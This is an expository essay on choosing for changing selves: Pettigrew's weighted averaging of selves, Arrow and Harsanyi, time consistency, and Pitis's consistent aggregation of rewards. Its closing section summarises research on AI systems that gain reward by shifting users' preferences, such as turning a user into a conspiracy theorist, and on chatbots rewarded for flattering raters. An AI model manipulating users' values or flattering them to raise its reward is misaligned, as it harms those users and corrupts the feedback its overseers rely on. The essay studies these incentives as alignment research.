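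Because the weights add up to 1, the rule takes an average. We saw that averaging can go badly wrong for stage utilities, but it does better here. Bricker describes a man with incurable cancer who can either live through a final year of decline or die before it. Suppose he has one self for each year of his life, and each self gives 100 to the longer life and 101 to the shorter. The sum is higher for the longer life (51 × 100 = 5,100) than for the shorter (50 × 101 = 5,050), even though every self prefers the shorter. The average is higher for the shorter life, at 101 to 100. If every self instead preferred the longer life, the average would be higher for that one, however happy his childhood was.

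### Why not combine preferences?

If we combined the selves' preferences directly, we wouldn't need to know how strong they are. Suppose three selves rank three careers in these orders:

- police officer, librarian, actor
- librarian, actor, police officer
- actor, police officer, librarian

Two of the three selves prefer police officer to librarian, two prefer librarian to actor, and two prefer actor to police officer, so majority voting produces a cycle.

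The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods can't solve the problem either. With three or more options, no method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive combined ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If every self prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
- No single self always gets its way.
- The combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each self ranks A and B.

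Pettigrew rejects the third condition. If someone puts three other careers between librarian and actor, that is some evidence that she greatly prefers being a librarian. The Borda count uses this evidence. With five options, it gives a self's favourite 5 points, the next 4, and so on, and then averages the points. In elections it encourages people to misreport their rankings, but selves can't do this because we combine the rankings they actually have. (A determined self could still teach itself to loathe its second choice.)

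However, positions in a ranking are only a rough guide to strength. Someone might want very much to join the police and hardly care about four other careers, or love all five almost equally. Pettigrew compares two groups whose members rank two options in the same way:

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Group 1, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
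| Group 2, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Group 2, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third members prefer A and the second prefers B. We should use the utilities if we know them, because a method that uses only these rankings must give both groups the same answer, even though the second member of group 2 has far more at stake than anyone else in that group.

We could also combine the selves' expected utilities, each calculated with that self's own beliefs. In an example from Pettigrew, two friends can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura gives the biography 3 and the drama −5, and is 75 per cent sure that it's the biography. Noni's utilities and beliefs are the other way round. For each of them, the expected utility of going is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1.

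If we average their expected utilities, going gets 1 and staying at home gets 0, so they should go. But if we average their utilities first, each film gets (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should stay at home whatever they believe. They agree about going only because each expects to see the film the other would hate. Pettigrew argues that when people agree for different reasons, we should combine the reasons, even though this can violate Arrow's first condition. He imagines two historians who have each found one of two documents that together prove a theory. Each doubts that the other has found anything, so both think the theory is unlikely, but their combined evidence establishes it.

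Combining utilities has its own difficulty, because the answer depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Matthias Hild pointed this out in 2001, and Pettigrew illustrates it with the two friends. If we describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", both friends give it a utility of 1, and averaging utilities now tells them to go. Pettigrew therefore requires a description that includes everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Aneri may find this hard to provide, because she doesn't yet know everything that matters to a police officer. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people can form preferences where they had none before, as well as reverse the ones they had.

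### Two arguments for averaging

Even if we combine utilities, we don't have to take a weighted average of them. Pettigrew argues that a compromise shouldn't be further from what the selves think than it has to be. We can picture each self as a point whose coordinates are its utilities for writing and for not writing. Chinara's first self is at (10, 4) and her second is at (1, 4). The compromise can't be (5, 6), because (5, 4) is closer to both selves.

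A theorem due to Bruno de Finetti shows that for any point that isn't a weighted average of the selves, some other point is closer to every self. This is never true of a weighted average. The first claim has a geometric proof. The weighted averages are exactly the points of the triangle (or similar shape) that has the selves as its corners. If a proposed compromise lies outside this shape, some point inside it or on its edge is nearest to the proposal. From that nearest point, the directions to the proposal and to any self are at least a right angle apart, so every self is closer to that point than to the proposal.

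This assumes that we measure distance in a straight line. Pettigrew derives that measure from five conditions. One is that swapping two of one self's utilities should increase its distance from another self if the two selves then no longer rank those options alike. If we instead added up the differences for each option, the swap might not change the distance, and the argument might not rule out every compromise that isn't a weighted average. With selves at (0, 0) and (2, 2), for example, no point would be closer to both than (0, 2). But (0, 2) ranks the second option higher when both selves are indifferent, which is a good reason to reject it.

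The argument works less well for the rule itself, because the rule allows the weights to depend on the history. If we give all the weight to the first self for the first option and to the second self for the second, we get (0, 2). But (1, 1) is closer to both selves' utilities in straight-line distance. So the argument supports using the same weights for every history, at least when the same selves exist in all of them.

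John Harsanyi had reached a weighted sum in a different way in 1955. His theorem is about people in a society, but we can apply it to selves by assuming that:

- each self's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms;
- the combined preferences satisfy them too;
- if every self is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined preferences are indifferent as well.

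The combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the self utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the combined expected utility of a lottery depends only on the expected utility that each self gives it. If we toss a fair coin to decide between two lotteries, each self's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, and the combined expected utility is likewise the average of its own two values. The same holds for any other odds, with a weighted average. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. If the combined preferences must also favour any lottery that some selves prefer and none oppose, we can make all the weights positive.

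The theorem doesn't require us to compare the selves' scales, because we can triple one self's utilities and divide its weight by three without changing the weighted sum. But for the same reason, a weight of 1/2 is meaningless until we fix the scales.

Two of Harsanyi's assumptions are questionable when applied to selves. The first is that all the selves accept the same probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that when beliefs differ, often no expected-utility ranking can respect every unanimous preference, which is the problem with the film. The second is that the list of selves is fixed, but Aneri's choice determines whether the police officer will exist. Letting every possible self judge every history would give a fixed list, but Bricker rejects this idea. For each mistake a man could have made, there is a possible self who made it, and Bricker sees no reason why those selves should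 help decide how prudent the man was.

One can question the second assumption too. Suppose one option gives a utility of 1 to the present self and 0 to the later one, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, each option is worth 1/2, and so is a coin toss between them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that between two people, the coin toss is fairer because it gives both a chance. It is less obvious that fairness matters within one life. But Pettigrew counted other selves' values because those selves could otherwise complain, and a self that never had a chance also seems to have a complaint.

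### Putting selves on the same scale

A weighted average makes sense only if a utility of 8 means the same for the police officer as for Aneri now. In a group with fixed members, it is enough for everyone to use the same unit, since adding a constant to one member's utilities raises the average for every option equally. But the police officer exists in only one of Aneri's two histories. If we add 4 to the officer's utilities, the police job is worth 12 to the officer instead of 8, and Aneri should then join the police whenever the weight given to her present self is below 5/8. We therefore have to fix the zero as well as the unit.

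Pettigrew considers and rejects several ways to compare the utilities of different selves. One is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. But then a man would raise his utility for lemon ice cream by thinking of worse tortures. Another is to ask Aneri to imagine being each of her selves and compare what that would be like, as Harsanyi suggested for different people. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people too much for them to imagine the result in advance.

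Even something like eating chocolate ice cream has a different utility for Aneri after the change. A complete outcome includes her career, and she comes to assign a higher utility to every outcome in which she is a police officer. Her later self is certain that she will be eating the ice cream as a police officer. How much better chocolate is than vanilla, with everything else held fixed, may stay the same, but that would give us only the unit and not the zero.

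His own solution is to measure changes in utility against differences the person already recognises. Suppose unemployment is worth 0 on Aneri's present scale, police work 4 and conservation 7. After some years in the police, she judges that police work has risen in value by the gap she used to see between unemployment and police work, so it is then worth 4 + 4 = 8 to her. She also judges that conservation has fallen by the gap she used to see between the two jobs, so it is then worth 7 − 3 = 4. These two judgements fix both the zero and the unit of her later scale. To choose a career now, she needs to predict only the first judgement.

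One could object that this method is circular. To judge that police work has risen by four units, she must compare how much she wants it now with how much she wanted it then, which is the comparison we were trying to explain. The method at least reduces the problem to a judgment people might be able to make without numbers, just as we can hear that two musical intervals are the same size without knowing the frequencies. It is better understood as a way of measuring strengths of desire than as a definition of what makes them equal.

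But it is an unreliable way of measuring them. The later Aneri has to remember how much she used to want things, and people's memories of an episode of pain can be wrong soon after it ends. The present Aneri has to guess what the later one will say. If she can say only that the police job will be worth between 7.5 and 10 to her later self, the present weight below which she should join the police is between 1/7 and 1/2.

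### Who gets how much weight?

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri observes that the rule itself requires only that the weights add up to 1. Fernando can therefore justify donating a tenth of his pension to charity by giving his present self a large weight, or justify refusing by giving his retired self a large one. He could also give his present self all the weight, as he might if he agreed with Moss that his present utilities already include his concern for the future. Burri concludes that the rule is more useful for checking a decision than for reaching one.

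Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences we would prefer to have. This works for Giang, who wants to become a little less serious. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) objects that these higher-order preferences often change too. Someone without children may prefer his present values, which put his friends first, but if he adopts a child he will probably prefer the values of a parent. We would then have to decide which of the higher-order preferences to use.

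Political theorists distinguish delegates, who carry out the wishes of the people they represent, from trustees, who do what they think is best for those people. The present self could represent later selves in either way. As a delegate, Fernando counts his retired self's wish to leave the money to his children simply because he will have that wish. As a trustee, he might decide that his retired self would have a better life by being more generous. A weighted average suits a delegate, because it takes each self's utilities as they are. But someone who gives less weight to selfish or foolish selves is partly acting as a trustee.

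Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality determines the weights, but he thinks some are more reasonable than others. Following Derek Parfit, he gives more weight to selves who are psychologically more connected to the present one, for example because they share more memories and values. As Burri explains, this is meant to keep people from becoming alienated from their own decisions, and from dropping their values whenever others would be easier to satisfy. This weighting supports Fernando's gift to charity, because his retired self will be less connected to his present one. But for the same reason, it implies that Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction, should spend the money on quirky portraits. The rule also allows her to favour her later values on moral grounds, as Burri suggested. But then we need to know how to weigh moral merit against connectedness and anything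 else that might matter.

When selves are weighted by connectedness, it also matters how we count them. If the present Aneri has a weight proportional to 1 and the police officer has a weight proportional to c, the police job is worth (4 + 8c)/(1 + c). Nobody is more connected to Aneri than she is to herself, so c is at most 1, the job is never worth more than 6, and she should always choose conservation. But if we count each of 30 years in the police as a separate self, the job is worth (4 + 240c)/(1 + 30c), and she should take it if c is more than 0.1. Values usually change gradually, so there may be no correct number of selves.

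Connectedness gives a better answer about a pill Bricker imagines that would make someone completely satisfied with whatever happens to him. Bricker's theory seems to recommend the pill for the same reason it recommended moving to Wyoming. He replies that such a sharp break in a person's preferences is like death, so the satisfied person would be someone else. He adds that identity may come in degrees, and that a full theory would have to account for this.

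Weights can do this. Suppose that taking the pill is worth 3 to the present self and 10 to the later one, and refusing is worth 6 to both. With equal weights, he should take it, by 6.5 to 6. If his later self gets half the weight of his present self, taking it is worth (3 + 5)/1.5, or about 5.3, so he should refuse. The same utilities could describe the move to Wyoming. But the philosopher would change gradually and keep his memories, so his later self might get more weight. If it gets 90 per cent of the present self's weight, moving is worth about 6.3 and he should go.

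The same weights can justify terrible choices. A drug might give someone a wonderful year and then turn her into a wretched person who has little in common with her present self. Say that taking it is worth 8 to her now, because she doesn't care about that person, and −10 to her later self, while refusing is worth 6 to both. If the later self gets a tenth of the present self's weight, taking the drug is worth (8 − 1)/1.1, or about 6.4, which is more than 6, so by this rule she should take it. Parfit thought that such great imprudence is morally wrong, much as harming another person is. If he is right, something other than connectedness has to protect the later self.

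One danger of giving later selves a lot of weight is that a choice someone was manipulated into can count as the better one. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. If his later self counts for enough, adopting was the better choice. We can accept this and still object to the government's methods, since the rule covers only what a person should choose, not what others may do to them.

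Past selves raise a different problem. Bricker describes a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that would make him famous after his death. Just as he finishes it, he falls fatally ill and finds that he no longer cares about fame. As his last act, he has to decide whether to send the manuscript to a publisher.

Some desires are conditional on our still having them. Suppose someone orders an enormous meal and plans to have dessert, but is too full to want it by the end. Skipping it frustrates none of her desires, because she wanted dessert only if she would still feel like it. The writer's ambition was not conditional in this way. If asked in his youth, he would have refused to leave the decision to a changed later self. Bricker therefore thinks that prudence must take earlier selves into account, though he mentions another conception on which only present and future preferences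 matter.

According to Burri, Pettigrew thinks we should give weight to past selves if we now justly benefit from sacrifices they made. This would help decide the case of Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, who wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her younger self simply enjoyed playing music, she owes that self nothing. If her younger self gave up music practice for the schoolwork that earned her the place, she may owe that self something, though it is hard to say how much.

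### Selves who care about each other

So far we have taken each self's utilities as given. People usually care about whether their later selves will be satisfied, and later selves may care about earlier ones. If the selves' utilities already include this concern, combining them may count some selves' satisfaction twice, as we saw with Fernando.

Suppose there are two selves. Let u_1 and u_2 be what a history is worth to each of them apart from its concern for the other, and let b be the strength of that concern:

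U_1 = u_1 + bU_2
U_2 = u_2 + bU_1

Each utility depends on the other, so we substitute the second equation into the first. This gives U_1 = u_1 + bu_2 + b²U_1, and therefore

U_1 = (u_1 + bu_2)/(1 − b²)
U_2 = (u_2 + bu_1)/(1 − b²).

This makes sense only if b is below 1. If b is 1, the equations have no solution unless u_1 and u_2 add up to 0. If b is more than 1, making a history better for the first self in its own right would lower U_1.

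With equal weights, the double counting does no harm, because U_1 + U_2 = (u_1 + u_2)/(1 − b). Both selves count for more, but by the same factor, so the ranking of histories doesn't change. With unequal weights, it does matter. If the first self has weight w, then u_1's share of the total is

(w + (1 − w)b)/(1 + b).

If w is 3/4 and b is 1/2, the present self gets 7/12 of the total weight. Someone who meant to give her present self three times as much weight as her later one has given it only 1.4 times as much. One-sided concern distorts even equal weights. If the first self cares about the second with b = 1/2 but the second doesn't care about the first, the average is ½(u_1 + ½u_2) + ½u_2, which gives the later self 3/5 of the total weight.

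This could affect Aneri's choice. Suppose that b is 1/2 and her utilities for both careers already include this concern. The police job is worth 4 to her now and 8 to her later self, so u_1 is 4 − ½ × 8 = 0 and u_2 is 8 − ½ × 4 = 6. For conservation, both are 7 − ½ × 7 = 3.5. If we combine these values instead, the police job gets 6(1 − w), which is more than conservation's 3.5 if w is below 5/12. With the original utilities, w had to be below 1/4.

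Before combining the utilities of a person's different selves, we should remove only the part of each utility that depends on how satisfied her other selves will be. In the ethics of groups, Ronald Dworkin argued for something closer to removing all concern for others. He thought that if we count people's preferences about what others should get, as well as about what they get themselves, some people will in effect count more than once. But if we removed all concern for other selves, we would also remove Chinara's desire for a finished book, since it is about a time when a different self will be alive. We would then be back to adding up v(1,1) and v(2,2), which would imply that she shouldn't write.

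That part may be hard to find. Someone who hopes to become a good mother wants her later self to be happy with her life, but she also wants that life to contain a child whom she loves. She may never have considered whether she would still want the child if her later self were indifferent to it. Unless she has a view about that, b has no definite value, and so there is no definite u_1 to combine.

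## Does the combined criterion stay the same as time passes?

A combined criterion often changes as time passes, even if the utilities that go into it stay the same. We can prevent this by fixing the weights at the start, but then the criterion gradually comes to depend mostly on the utilities that discount the future least.

Fernando's pension shows how the combined criterion can change. Suppose that giving 10 per cent, 5 per cent or nothing to charity is worth 10, 5 and 0 to him now, and 0, 8 and 10 to his retired self. Whenever he decides, he gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his other self a weight of 1/4.

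| Share for charity | Global utility now | Global utility in retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 per cent | 5.75 | 7.25 |
| Nothing | 2.5 | 7.5 |

He now wants to give 10 per cent, but once he retires he will want to give nothing. This is because the larger weight goes to the present self, which will then be his retired self. Neither self's utilities will have changed.

### Moving the clock

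A person is dynamically consistent if a plan that is best when she makes it is still best when the time comes to carry it out. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied which ways of discounting make a person dynamically consistent. Suppose the weight of a utility depends only on its delay, and let D(d) be the weight at a delay of d periods. From period 0, a utility in period 11 counts D(11)/D(10) times as much as one in period 10. When period 10 arrives, it counts D(1)/D(0) times as much. If these ratios differ, she will rank some pair of rewards one way in advance and the other way at the time. To be consistent, she must therefore use a constant discount factor, which multiplies the weight by the same amount for each further period of delay.

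Many people seem to discount the near future more steeply than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, each time she could contribute, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence.

Researchers often look for such reversals by asking all their questions on one day. As we saw with Koopmans's stationarity, though, answers given on one day don't determine what someone will prefer later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions on how someone ranks two dated payments:

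- Stationarity: her ranking stays the same if we move both payments by the same amount of time and she judges them on the same day as before.
- Time invariance: her ranking stays the same if we move both payments and the day of judgement by the same amount.
- Time consistency: her ranking stays the same if we move only the day of judgement.

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and consistency imply the third. For example, moving only the day of judgement has the same effect as moving both it and the payments forward, then moving the payments back. Time invariance keeps the ranking of the payments the same in the first step, and stationarity keeps it the same in the second, so together they imply consistency.

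Someone can be time consistent without satisfying the other two. Suppose a woman drinks wine only on her birthday, which is in ten days. She prefers to have wine on day 10 and not to have it on day 9, which violates stationarity. But her preferences about both days will be the same when those days come. Schwarz, who also uses an example about wine on day 10, concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

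### Asking again after four weeks

Halevy tested the three conditions separately on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, they chose between $100 that day and various amounts a week later, and between $100 in week 4 and various amounts in week 5. In week 4, they chose again between $100 that day and various amounts a week later. Each set of choices shows how much a student needed to be paid to wait a week.

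If a student is stationary, her two amounts from week 0 are the same. If she is time invariant, the amount for an immediate $100 is the same in week 0 as in week 4. If she is consistent, the amount she named in advance for week 4 is the one she asks for when week 4 arrives. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows:

| Conditions satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Only stationarity | 25 |
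| Only time consistency | 15 |
| Only time invariance | 12 |
| None | 24 |

56 students, or 48 per cent, were consistent, and 15 of these were not stationary. If we ignore differences of a dollar, 60 per cent were consistent. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 gave stationary answers in week 0, so a study that ended then would have missed their inconsistency. In week 4, 37 of the inconsistent students were less patient than they had planned to be, which the temptation of immediate money could explain, but 24 were more patient. This isn't significantly different from an even split.

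A coin toss decided whether the choices from week 0 or week 4 would count, so cautious students might have repeated their earlier answers to reduce their risk. Halevy therefore ran a second version with 59 students who didn't know in advance that they would choose again. Of these students, 42 per cent were consistent.

The answers concern money, so they may reflect students' bank balances more than their attitudes to time. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who took the immediate $100 over every later amount in week 0 or in week 4, only 4 were time invariant. A student who has run out of cash in week 4 may take the immediate money even though she discounts her future wellbeing exactly as she did before.

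### Consistent parts and an inconsistent whole

Suppose now that someone gives equal weight to two objectives, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with a discount factor of 0.5. They could belong to two of her selves, two of her motives or two members of her household. She can have a reward worth 10 to both objectives, or wait one more period for a reward worth 12 to both. The patient objective always favours waiting, because 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The impatient one never does, because 0.5 × 12 = 6. But their average changes sides:

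| | 10 at the earlier date | 12 one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier date is now | 10 | 12 × ½(0.9 + 0.5) = 8.4 |
| Earlier date is ten periods away | 10 × ½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 1.75 | 12 × ½(0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹) ≈ 1.89 |

She plans to wait for the 12. But if she still weighs the objectives equally when the tenth period arrives, she will take the 10. The impatient objective barely affects her plan at first because it multiplies a reward ten periods away by about 0.001. It has more effect on her choice when the reward is close.

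*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that this happens with any weighted sum of discounted utilities that differ only in their discount factors, if at least two different factors have positive weight. The sum is always present-biased, meaning that it discounts a delay less the further away that delay is. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a utility t periods away gets an average weight of 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe people who give in to temptation. A person could therefore look present-biased even though each of her motives has a constant discount rate.

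Other ways of combining the utilities don't help. According to a theorem in Jackson and Yariv's *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), if people differ at all in their discount factors, every method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it ignores a unanimous preference or makes someone a dictator. Jackson and Yariv conclude in *Collective Time Preferences* that decision makers with several "personalities" must be inconsistent too.

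To see why, suppose the two objectives use the same utilities for single periods, and the combined criterion adds up those utilities with a weight D(t) for each period. To respect unanimity, D(t) must then be a weighted sum of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes stationarity, so by Koopmans's result the ratio of each period's weight to the one before must be constant. But with equal weights on the objectives, the ratios are 0.7, 0.757, 0.806 and so on, rising towards 0.9. They are constant only if one objective has all the weight.

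Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this definition treats stationarity as part of consistency over time, which is justified only if the combined criterion is also time invariant. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a criterion that changes with the date could be consistent.

The same objection applies to an experiment in which Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent counted as consistent. But Millner and Heal point out that nobody had to reconsider a plan after time had passed, so the choices are evidence only about stationarity.

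### Keeping the first day's weights

Millner and Heal show exactly how the weights must change. If objective i has discount factor ρ_i and initial weight w_i, its weight at time τ must be proportional to

w_i ρ_i^τ.

This is because today's criterion weights everything objective i gains from the next period onwards by w_i times ρ_i. If tomorrow's weights are proportional to these products, tomorrow's ranking of the future will match today's.

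In our example, the patient objective's share of the weight rises from 50 per cent to 95 per cent after five periods and 99.7 per cent after ten. Waiting for the 12 is then worth about 10.79, so she carries out her plan. We could also say that her weights never changed and she still values each reward as she would have from period 0. Millner and Heal prove that the two descriptions are equivalent.

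They defend consistency with a story about Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half on a wild life while Bertha has saved. If the planner's criterion is time invariant, she ignores the past and takes some of Bertha's savings to make the sisters' shares equal again. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

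But the formula lowers Ada's weight even if she has enjoyed nothing. Suppose the sisters' annual discount factors are 0.5 for Ada and 0.9 for Bertha, and a court freezes the inheritance for ten years. A consistent planner who gave their utilities equal weight at the start must weight Bertha's about 357 times as heavily as Ada's when the money is released. Ada is then 70 and cares very much about what she has at that age, although she cared little about it at 60.

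Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of how successive groups decide, such as generations of citizens that each vote on how fast to use up their country's oil. Past and future citizens have no vote, so each generation applies its own opinions afresh. If a person's motives last throughout her life, they resemble the twins, but her successive selves may be more like the generations.

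### Rewards that remember

The same problem arises when we add rewards for single steps. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent who can either work or play in each period. Playing gives 0.5 to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 to one with a factor of 0.9. If we add the two objectives' values, we get:

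| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combination ranks two options equally whenever all the objectives do. The rule for combining objectives must also work for any set of objectives and be sensitive to each of them. No combined criterion can meet all these conditions if its preferences depend only on the current state. The main argument for two objectives is as follows.

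1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w_1V_1 + w_2V_2, plus a constant.
2. Take two plans that could follow a certain step, and let d_1 and d_2 be the differences in their value for the two objectives. By dynamic consistency, putting the step first multiplies these differences by discount factors γ_1 and γ_2. It multiplies the combined difference by some factor γ.
3. The combined difference with the step in front is therefore both w_1γ_1d_1 + w_2γ_2d_2 and γ(w_1d_1 + w_2d_2).
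4. If the plans are equally good for the second objective but not for the first, d_2 is 0 and γ must equal γ_1. By choosing plans that differ only for the second objective, we find that γ must equal γ_2 too. So the objectives must have the same discount factor.

Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. These weights are the same as Millner and Heal's, except that Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action. The weights then depend on what has happened as well as on the date.

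The combined reward for playing now depends on the past, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, which we can include in the state.

Pitis doesn't think this settles how to choose over time, because the first period's preferences then determine everything that follows. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights mix the updated old weights (with share η) and fresh weights that reflect the agent's current priorities (with share 1 − η).

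In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional break, at most once every ten periods, instead of constant play. If η is 0, it plays for five periods and then once every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the agent's standards in the first period. If η is 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by those standards but takes no account of its new liking for breaks. If η is 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 periods and then takes a break every ten. This is worth 3.105, only 3 per cent less than when η is 1. However, η is one more weight that somebody has to choose.

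### Naive, sophisticated and resolute

Someone whose criterion will change can also deal with this by choosing differently, without changing the criterion. Suppose our chooser weighs the two objectives equally whenever she decides. In period 0, she can pay a fee to lock her savings away and receive 11.5 in period 11. If she doesn't, she can choose in period 10 between taking 10 immediately and waiting until period 11 for 12.

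- If she is naive, she picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that she will follow it. She leaves the savings unlocked, intending to wait for the 12, but takes the 10 when she can.
- If she is sophisticated, she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best option given that prediction. She expects to take the 10, so she pays to lock the savings away.
- If she is resolute, she adopts the best plan and carries it out even though she would now choose differently if she hadn't made it. She leaves the savings unlocked and waits for the 12.

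| Approach | Result | Value in period 0 | Value in period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 in period 10 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | 11.5 in period 11 | 1.81 | 8.05 |
| Resolute | 12 in period 11 | 1.89 | 8.4 |

The resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by the standards of both periods, since 12 is better than 11.5 on the same day by either standard. This is a strong argument for resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book.

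The difficulty comes in period 10, when waiting is worth 8.4 to her and taking the money is worth 10. The plan has already saved her the fee, and she won't have to pay it if she now abandons the plan. A defender can say that having made the plan gives her a reason to follow it. But if she knows in period 0 that she won't act on that reason, she can't choose to be resolute, and paying the fee is the best she can do. With Pitis's changing weights, she wouldn't need resolve, because by period 10 she would prefer to wait.

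### Profiting from a change of mind

Philosophers often argue that preferences are irrational if a trader could use them to take someone's money. The Encyclopedia's example is Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with C and $100, pays a dollar each time to trade for a computer he prefers, and after three trades has C and $97.

A changing criterion can have a similar effect. Suppose our chooser is due to receive 10 in period 10. A trader offers to replace this with 12 in period 11 for a fee of 0.1 now. She accepts, since the 12 is worth 1.89 to her now and the 10 is worth only 1.75, a difference greater than the fee. In period 10 the trader offers her 9 immediately for the 12, and she accepts again, since the 12 is now worth only 8.4 to her. She ends up with 9 in period 10 instead of 10, and has also paid the 0.1 fee. Fernando could lose money in the same way by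 paying to sign up for the donation and then paying to get out of it.

If she foresees the second offer, she will refuse the first, so this trader can exploit her only if she is naive. The Encyclopedia notes that more elaborate schemes can exploit people with circular preferences like Alex's even when they foresee the offers. Foresight doesn't protect our chooser from every loss either, since the sophisticated chooser paid for a lock that she wouldn't have needed if she could have trusted herself.

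Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational. One reason to agree is that a trader could make the same profit by selling the first trade to a patient mother and the second to the impatient daughter who inherits her claim, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational. We might expect one person's selves to coordinate better, because she can make plans and usually remembers them. But to be completely safe from exploitation, she would have to keep her original weights. A woman who comes to care about charity at 50 would have to go on choosing by the weights she set at 30. A sure loss shows that her two choices fit together badly, but not that either criterion was a mistake.

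### When a choice changes later utilities

So far, each objective has kept its own utilities. But some choices change those utilities, and a criterion can then favour making someone easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for recommender systems, chatbots and other programs that affect what their users want.

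In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By his present standards, each conspiracy video is worth −100. If he watches one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further video is worth 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 by both sets of standards.

We could score each video by Bob's standards at the time, which means adding up the diagonal values v(1,1), v(2,2) and so on from our earlier table. Three videos in a row then total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. We could instead use the first row of that table, so that Bob's initial standards judge everything, or the last row, so that his final standards do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria:

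| Criterion | Whose standards judge each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Making him easier to please, if the later gains outweigh the early losses |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost any influence that he ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping him as he is, or leading him into a life that he will dislike |
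| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Influence that these standards favour, even if it takes him away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step | Only actions that leave the development of his standards unchanged |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays off immediately |
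| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever those standards favour, even if it takes him away from them |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Only policies that none of these standards rank below doing nothing |

According to Carroll and colleagues, many existing systems resemble the first three. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use the user's standards at the moment of clicking. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come closer to final reward, which creates an incentive to flatter the rater.

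Initial reward can be unsafe even though the system gains nothing by changing the standards used to judge it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his standards, it will keep him one, and will bring him back if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. By his initial standards, the system should push him into that life and keep him there, even though he loses 10 per step by his later standards. The example of Chinara's book involves the same conflict. It may be reasonable for her to sacrifice her later satisfaction for something she values now, but it is more troubling if a program persuades her to do it.

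Making the system more short-sighted helps only in some cases. If it looks only one step ahead, it won't show Bob the first conspiracy video, because the gains come later. But it will show clickbait, which gets attention at once and later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that looks further ahead can account for that loss of trust, but it also has time to influence users in slower ways and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with two sets of standards and one irreversible change between them, that real-time reward favours the change over a long enough period if the change raises the long-run average reward per step.

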